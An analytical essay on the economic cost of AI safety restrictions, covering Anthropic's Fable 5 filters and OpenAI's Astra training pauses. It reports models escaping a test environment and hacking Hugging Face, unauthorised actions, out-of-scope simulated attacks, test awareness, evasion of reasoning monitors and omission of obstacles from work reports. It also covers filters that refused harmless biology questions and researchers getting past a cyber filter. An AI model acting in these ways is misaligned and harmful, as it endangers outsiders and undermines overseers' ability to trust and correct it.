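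The fallback limits the economic loss. Suppose that Fable 5's own answers are worth S, those of Opus 4.8 are worth W, and the filter blocks a share b of requests. The average answer is then worth

(1 − b)S + bW

so the filter costs b(S − W), the blocked share times the gap in value between the two models. As long as S is greater than W, the average can't fall below W, however much the filter blocks. A filter of this kind can take away the stronger model's advantage, but it can't make the stronger model worth less than the weaker one. Step 5 of the objection then fails for misuse, provided that the switch works and costs nothing.

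Anthropic tested all three models on several kinds of work:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gain over Opus 4.8 that Fable 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 93% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 30% |

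The result on Terminal-Bench is worse than the formula predicts. The filter interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and the stronger and weaker models were 5.3 points apart, so Fable 5 should have lost about 1.1 points, but it lost 3.7. Chance may explain some of the difference, because each score comes from only a few hundred trials. The gap between the models may also be wider on tasks that resemble cybersecurity, and Opus 4.8 may do badly when it takes over another model's half-finished job.

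The loss can be even larger without a working fallback. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5 scored zero on every AutomationBench business task that the filter interrupted. Its overall score was 17.1%, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8. The filter may explain only part of that gap, because Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5.

The filter is meant to remove Fable 5's advantage in hacking itself. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On another hacking test, the filter flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts.

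The filter also took up staff time. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Fewer than one session in twenty

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The 5% figure covers all the blocked subjects together, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for people who work on one of them. The announcement also warned that Opus 4.8 would handle most requests about biology and chemistry.

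According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, one user posted a screenshot of Fable 5 refusing the request "Tell me about mitochondria." Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, couldn't get an answer to anything, even "hello", the report said. He suspected that biological topics in his chat history were the cause. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* noted that Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery. The filter therefore shut out some of the customers most likely to be interested.

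Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that an interruption in 5% of sessions is tolerable for short questions but not for an eight-hour autonomous job. If each step of a task had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, a 10-step conversation would have a 1% chance of interruption and a 1,000-step job would have a 63% chance. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so false alarms are most likely on the jobs where that lead is largest.

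Anthropic admitted at the launch that the filter was stricter than ideal. It later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Releasing the model with the broad filter instead of waiting left biologists very little worse off, since they could use Opus 4.8 either way, and gave everyone else a better model sooner. But biologists still missed most of what was new in the model, which an unrestricted release would have given them.

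### A limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with a further restriction on people building frontier AI, such as those designing AI chips or systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. According to the original system card passage, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), Fable 5 would give less effective help with these requests, without telling the user about the restriction or handing the requests to another model.

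In that passage, Anthropic also estimated that this limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Critics take their figures from the same passage. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes it, so it doesn't confirm the estimate independently. The 0.03% can't be compared directly with the 5% figure, which is a share of sessions rather than traffic.

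If Anthropic's estimate was right, the blocked share was tiny, but a hidden limit has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. People who can't tell which answers Anthropic has weakened have reason to distrust every answer on the subject. Researchers testing the model can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from the limit. With a visible fallback, they would at least know when to try another product. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told the Wall Street Journal that the hidden limit had met with "uniform disdain".

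By 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden restriction with a visible one, which sends the same kind of request to an Opus model and tells the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop rivals from using its model to build their own. He suspects the reasons are partly competitive. A filter that holds back competitors could raise Anthropic's profits while reducing the benefit to the public, so safety may account for only part of what Fable 5's users lost.

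### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Users who complained that harmless questions were blocked were probably right, and would have been even if the filter were very accurate. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It then blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

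Yet this filter reduces the model's average value very little, because it blocks only about 1% of requests. If Fable 5's answer is worth 100 and the fallback's answer is worth 80, the average loss is about 0.2 per request, or 0.2% of the model's value. Most people therefore never notice the filter, even though it is nearly always wrong when it blocks a request.

But the loss is uneven. If biologists send most of the 10,094 blocked requests, they may lose nearly all the benefit of the stronger model, while the average customer loses almost none.

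Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the example, suppose that a wider margin catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The filter would then block 49,995 harmless requests. That is about 40,000 more than before to stop four more harmful ones, or roughly 10,000 for each.

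If each handover to the weaker model costs a user 10 cents, stopping one more harmful request costs $1,000. That is a low price if the request would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but a high one if the answer is already easy to find. The same margin can therefore make sense in virology but be wasteful in routine programming.

### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't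 reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past part of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including those of its rivals, could do the same. It argued that if every company had to recall models for such narrow failures, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if its tests were right, the order prevented little harm.

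The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests were right, this is the kind of poor tradeoff under outside pressure that Redwood warned about. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

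The suspension lasted 18 full days, about 5% of a year. If use is spread evenly, it affected about the same share of a year's sessions as the original filter. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after only 12 weeks, and the suspension took up more than a fifth of that time. The filter's imperfection led indirectly to the suspension, which restricted use much more than the filter itself did.

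Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the press reports give figures for lost revenue or customers. At the run rate Anthropic gave in May, 18 days of company-wide sales would be about $2.3 billion. The direct loss was presumably a small fraction of that, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and many subscriptions included Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June.

The indirect loss could be larger. *Fable in Shackles*, an investor's commentary written during the suspension, predicts that customers outside the United States will invest in local alternatives now that they have seen how quickly Washington can cut off an American model. It also predicts that some American companies will run their own models, but it gives no data on customers who had left. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order,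 advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would add to the direct cost of safety.

Another safeguard, a data storage requirement, may have lost Anthropic more business than the blocked subjects did. To detect attempts to get round the filter, Anthropic required business customers to let it store their Fable 5 data for 30 days, even if they normally allowed no storage. Anthropic admitted that this "carries real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz listed the requirement among the causes of the third-quarter slowdown. In September Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without storage again. It also promised a replacement, developed with more than 100 customers, that would keep the data on each customer's own systems.

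### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August. In its own tests, the change cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker Opus 5 by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

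An 85% fall in blocked requests may reduce the lost value by much less than 85%. Opus 5 can probably explain mitochondria nearly as well as Fable 5 can, so sending it that question loses little value. Suppose that 85 of every 100 blocked requests are everyday questions, each losing 1 unit of value, and the other 15 are research requests, each losing 50. Unblocking all the everyday questions would recover only 85 of the 835 units lost, or about 10%.

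The size of the loss in research depends on the task. On the hardest questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1%, not far ahead of Opus 4.8 at 40%. But in a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those of Mythos 5 to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 later designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, and nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic says is typical in the field.

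Even so, a filter that blocks protein design delays new medicines less than these results might suggest, because many of the remaining obstacles are in policy and operations, as Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges.

Anthropic changed the cybersecurity filter on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1, and expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code. Part of the expected reduction came from letting the public use the model to find software flaws, which it used to block, rather than from getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The public still could not use the model to write attacks that exploit those flaws.

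As with Mythos, premise 3 of the objection fits only the first step, from weaker models to Fable 5. Fable 5 had a much broader filter than those models, but Anthropic restricted the more capable Fable 5.1 less in cybersecurity, though it still restricted biological research. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 52.3% for Opus 5. The filter still removed more than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of Opus 5.

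### When useful and harmful work need the same knowledge

The goal of Google DeepMind's safety plan is to block harmful uses and allow beneficial ones. Better classifiers can bring developers closer to that goal, but some requests contain no sign of which kind of use is intended. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A question about either process could come from a drug company or from someone planning an attack.

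This kind of overlap already exists in AI. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model outperformed specialised protein models without being trained specifically for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The base-rate example shows how this overlap limits even an excellent filter. Suppose that 9,000 of the 9,999 harmless requests merely sound dangerous, like the question about mitochondria, and that the other 999 ask for exactly the same information as the harmful ones. A filter that interpreted every request correctly could clear the 9,000, but it would have to treat the 999 and the 95 harmful requests alike, because their wording doesn't distinguish them. If it blocked them all, 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and if it allowed them all,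 it would stop none of the 95 harmful ones.

A long conversation may reveal a user's intent when a single question does not. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and those with the most resources to do so, such as state weapons programmes, are among the actors it fears most. Intent is therefore hardest to judge in the advanced research that makes a frontier model valuable to scientists.

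### Letting verified users through

A developer can get past this limit by finding out who is asking. Suppose recognised scientists send 90% of the 999 research requests in the example, and Anthropic verifies all of those scientists. The filter would then block the 95 harmful requests and only about 100 harmless ones, compared with 9,999 harmless ones at the start. Verification turns part of the content filter into a limit on who has access, though people without approval still get the weaker model's answers.

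Anthropic has moved in this direction, but more slowly than biologists might have hoped. It said in June that some researchers would get access "in the coming weeks". In September it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme for Mythos 5.1, which it had developed with the US government. Only a set of US organisations could use the model at first. By November, life scientists could apply to use the advanced abilities of its successor, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's page on that model.

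Verification reduces the loss only for people who can pass it. A university laboratory can show what it works on, but independent researchers and young companies may have little evidence to prove their intentions, and a foreign scientist may have to wait for a government's permission. A verified user can also be malicious or lose control of an account. Anthropic therefore keeps some safeguards on the versions it offers to vetted scientists, loosening the rules for biology but not for unrelated subjects such as hacking.

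## OpenAI's Astra models: limited features, paused training and a shelved release

Anthropic mainly limited who could use its strongest models and what those models would answer, while OpenAI also slowed development. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, without some of its most advanced functions, and shelved the planned next version. These events are the best test so far of what limiting the pace of development costs, although OpenAI has published very few financial figures. The share of that cost due to safety is also hard to determine, because some of the problems OpenAI stopped to fix would have bothered customers anyway.

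### The first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved.

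On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Under the company's safety policy, a model is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a goal.

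On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. His statement is close to premise 3 of the objection, that the necessary restriction grows with capability.

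Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI still said it had "incurred great cost". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes substantial engineering work and many research jobs that had to wait until OpenAI moved them to safer environments.

New monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. This is a 20% safety tax in Leike's terms, but only on the monitored work. If that work used a third of OpenAI's computing power, the company's total use would rise by less than 7%.

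### Astra without its advanced security functions

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. A day after that, business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month were getting it too (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. If he is right, many paying customers could use an AGI for most kinds of work within days of its launch.

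Security work was the exception. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use the advanced functions at first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue would widen access later. This restriction affected the market for defensive cybersecurity, which OpenAI saw as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has published an estimate of the sales OpenAI gave up.

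OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop other customers' legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. If the system that monitors for misaligned behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it may prompt the user to review the action. If the task is running in a company's own software connected to Astra, it stops instead. As with Fable 5's filter, false alarms are most disruptive on long jobs.

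### The second pause and the shelved model

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error in its training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally, and resumed on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

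During this pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal safety tests, the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

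When OpenAI resumed training, it cut its frontier models off from the live internet, so they now practise browsing on stored web pages. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said it had also reserved substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). The results now help it decide whether training can proceed.

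This restriction may have little economic effect, because it applies to training and the product can still use the web. OpenAI says that models don't need the live internet for training or for most testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve enough, but it hasn't said how it will decide that they have.

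Physically cutting data centres off would be much more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost.

Some of the work done during the pause also helped people outside OpenAI. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, and a repaired version has since been released. But the new defences may still have gaps. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier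 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, the new Astra scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

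### What the delays cost

The known delays were all short:

| Delay | Length | What it held up |
|---|---|---|
| First training pause | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release |
| Hold on the largest run | Until 28 August | Future versions of Astra |
| Second training pause | 11 days | Training and internal use of the most capable models |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days | The next public version of Astra |

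The last figure is the time from the planned release, on an unknown day in October, to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. It applies only if the new model replaced the shelved one. If OpenAI would otherwise have released both, customers lost an intermediate version for a few weeks.

Some of the direct costs were tiny relative to OpenAI's revenue. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is less than four hours of revenue at the annual revenue run rate of just over $40 billion reported in August. OpenAI hasn't published the costs of the engineering work, the idle research projects or the red-teaming, which were probably much larger.

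The cost of releasing a product late depends on how much it would have added to sales. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10% from the day of its release, a delay of 17 to 47 days would cost between 0.5% and 1.3% of a year's revenue. That is $330 million to $900 million at the run rate of nearly $70 billion that Axios reported from unnamed sources, or $190 million to $520 million at $40 billion. The 10% is only an assumption, and the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue because OpenAI would also have had to pay for the computing power to serve the extra customers.

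A more pessimistic estimate treats the two training pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, as a delay to all of OpenAI's future income. At a discount rate of 10%, a reasonable figure for a risky company, that delay would remove about 0.65% of the company's value. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The loss would be about $9 billion at that valuation, or about $5.5 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion.

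This second method probably overstates the loss, because existing products stayed on sale and much of the research continued. But neither estimate includes customers who left permanently. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals, and a customer who rebuilds its software around a competitor's model may not come back.

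Investors don't seem to have panicked. The report about the $1.4 trillion valuation came out during the second pause, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. But that was the valuation OpenAI was seeking, and investors might have refused it.

Even at the higher estimate of $9 billion, the delay could be a good investment for OpenAI itself. Suppose that a serious incident caused by a released model would wipe $140 billion, or 10%, off a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The delay would pay for itself if it made such an incident just over 6 percentage points less likely. If the delay cost $900 million, a reduction of less than 1 point would be enough.

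### A cheaper model that is nearly as good

OpenAI's customers also had a substitute for GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI upgraded its lighter model to GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. The prices match that ratio, since GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra must have cost $10 and $50. Those Astra prices follow from Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), which reports that the new Astra, at $8 and $40, is 20% cheaper.

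Among their successors, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. The test measures whether a model's changes to real software are good enough for the project's maintainers to accept.

Suppose half a point means one more acceptable change per 200 tasks, and a task costs $1 with Sol and $5 with Astra. A company that moved 200 tasks from Sol to Astra would pay $800 more for one more acceptable change, so the move is worthwhile only if that change is worth over $800. If the gap between the models were 5 points, the threshold would fall to $80.

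The strongest model may therefore add very little value on routine programming, even for customers who can use it without restrictions. These customers lost little when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a few weeks, just as users lose little to Fable 5's filter when the weaker model answers equally well.

The gap matters more on harder or less familiar work. InfoCity gives GPT-6.2 Astra 1,318 points and GPT-6.2 Sol 1,259 in a ranking of 3D modelling. Under the usual formula for such rankings, people would prefer Astra's work about 58% of the time. In scientific research, one answer that only the stronger model can find might be worth more than thousands of routine software changes.

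The price difference may also understate what the strongest model contributes. If OpenAI trained Sol on Astra's output, part of Sol's value comes from Astra, and a long pause in building larger models would eventually slow progress on the cheaper ones too.

Sol isn't a much safer substitute, either. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical in cybersecurity. In an internal test, GPT-6.2 Sol ran its own code on the target in 50.5% of attempts, 3 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that replaced the best model with a cheaper one of nearly equal ability would save money, but the reason for the restrictions would remain.

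### A stronger model that does less

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the clearest real example of step 5 of the objection, that an AI becomes less valuable as it becomes more capable. In the same internal test, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on security work. It admits that these limits block some legitimate research, and that both new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the security tasks they still allow.

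The model's capability and restrictions both increased, but the restrictions increased faster, and the product became less useful. Premise 3 fits this release better than it fits Anthropic's later models, which became more capable while their limits loosened. OpenAI also planned a version with looser limits, but only a small group with separate approval would get it at launch, according to the company's safety report on the model, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

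But the reversal applies to only one field. Suppose that security work makes up 5% of what customers use Astra for, and that the new model is 30% less useful there but 6% more useful everywhere else. The new model is still worth 4.2% more overall. With the same changes in usefulness, security would have to make up more than a sixth of use before the stronger model became worth less than the older one. Customers can also avoid the loss as long as OpenAI keeps selling them the older model.

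The same could happen in other fields. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High, one level below Critical, in biology and chemistry, and has begun preparing safeguards for a model that reaches Critical in those fields. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model it has sold to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If a later model needed similar limits on biology and AI research, it would be less useful for the work that advocates of AGI expect to bring the largest gains.

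### Whether alignment is part of the product

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it didn't reliably do only what it was allowed to do, and most customers would call that a defect. A company that asks an agent to repair one database doesn't want it to alter another. The delay therefore shouldn't be counted only as a loss caused by safety, as this account has counted every delay so far. OpenAI also concluded that the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

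Such a defect can cost more than the extra ability is worth. Suppose a strong agent does work worth 10 per task, but in 2% of tasks it oversteps its instructions and causes its owner 300 in damage. On average it is worth only 4 per task. A weaker agent that does work worth 6 and oversteps in 0.1% of tasks, causing the same damage, is worth 5.7, so a sensible customer would choose it. If the developer spends a few weeks bringing the strong agent's rate down to 0.1%, its value rises from 4 to 9.7.

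Releasing the strong agent immediately would have earned less than its full value of 10, so counting all 10 as lost during the delay would exaggerate the cost of safety. In this example, the delay costs the developer at most 4 per task, and the developer then gets a product worth more than twice as much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims more generally that alignment may be the binding constraint on deployment, the one limit that must be relaxed before a company can deploy more. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description well, because it was already capable enough to sell, and making it more intelligent wouldn't have brought the release forward unless it also stayed within its scope. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper, similarly says that unsafe systems cannot be used well. If both are right, developers who want to make money from AGI will have to pay for alignment anyway,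 which removes part of the supposed conflict between safety and profit.

OpenAI already markets alignment as a feature. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says customers can "delegate tasks with greater confidence" to the model. When OpenAI tested whether models given very hard or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

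A reliable agent also needs less supervision, which reduces delays from waiting for human approval. OpenAI says it wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger its monitoring, which would also spare customers the interruptions monitoring causes.

But customers can only pay for the alignment they can see. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports less favourable results from the UK's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out unrequested simulated attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that this happened in a minority of cases even when the instructions explicitly stated the task's limits.

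Futurum also reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to recognise in its reasoning that someone was testing it. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in tests but differently in use. Futurum didn't consider Astra unsafe for businesses, but thought OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model needed qualifying.

OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a fault that customers would presumably dislike. The model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, such as a problem that had stopped it from finishing part of a job. OpenAI disclosed the fault and is investigating its cause. A developer will fix a flaw before release if it expects the flaw to cost more than the delay, but customers can't easily penalize the developer for omissions they don't notice.

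### Danger to people who aren't customers

A model can be profitable for its users while putting other people at risk, which is the larger weakness in this reply to the objection. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents.

A small change to the earlier example shows the problem. Suppose an agent earns its user 100 on a job but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 500,000 in damage. If the damage falls on the user's own systems, the expected loss is 500 and the user won't use the agent. If it falls on a stranger's systems and the user doesn't have to pay, the user gains 100 while society as a whole loses 400 on average. Demand for alignment would keep the agent off the market in the first case but not in the second. Liability rules like Aguirre's could solve this if the victims can find out whose agent did the damage and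 the people responsible can afford to pay.

Customers may even prefer an agent that ignores other people's rules, for example by getting past a website's restrictions to collect data they want. Commercially, "alignment" usually means obedience to the customer, and an agent that reliably follows a criminal's instructions is more useful to the criminal than one that strays from them.

Getting a model to follow instructions could cost OpenAI little. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that, in a test by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. OpenAI's safeguards against attacks were switched off, and the network was smaller and simpler than a real one, with no security staff watching it. The public version has stricter limits. These protect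 potential victims, but the customers who lose useful functions get little of the benefit. The lost functions are therefore a cost of safety to OpenAI, however well the model follows instructions.

Market pressure is also weak during training. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents inside the company rather than product failures that affected customers. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable agent, but they have little say over how a developer trains the next one or what that model might do to outsiders before it goes on sale.

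The misalignment that worries researchers most might never reduce sales, because a system that hid its own aims while doing excellent work for every customer would look like a very good product. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Both tendencies make it harder for OpenAI or its customers to find out whether the model has hidden aims, though neither shows that it does.

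## Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause, and rivals who do not restrict

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly because it couldn't count on its rivals to pause too. A company that restricts its AI when its rivals don't can lose far more than the value the restriction itself removes, and may not make the world much safer.

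### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to work on safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

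The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
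| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, which is the case the other three don't cover. Anthropic would also lose the most by pausing in that situation.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that a model doesn't qualify if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic also says there that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company when its commercial reasons to continue are strongest.

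Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.

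The last reason was that a single company might find the later safeguards impossible to build. Anthropic gave the example of security against the most capable state attackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

This is useful evidence on premise 3 of the objection, that restriction must grow with capability. Anthropic says it introduced its existing safeguards, which mainly guard against chemical and biological weapons, at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it expected the next levels to be much harder. That prediction deserves less weight than its experience with the existing safeguards, because Anthropic had barely defined what the later levels would require.

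### Pausing alone and pausing together

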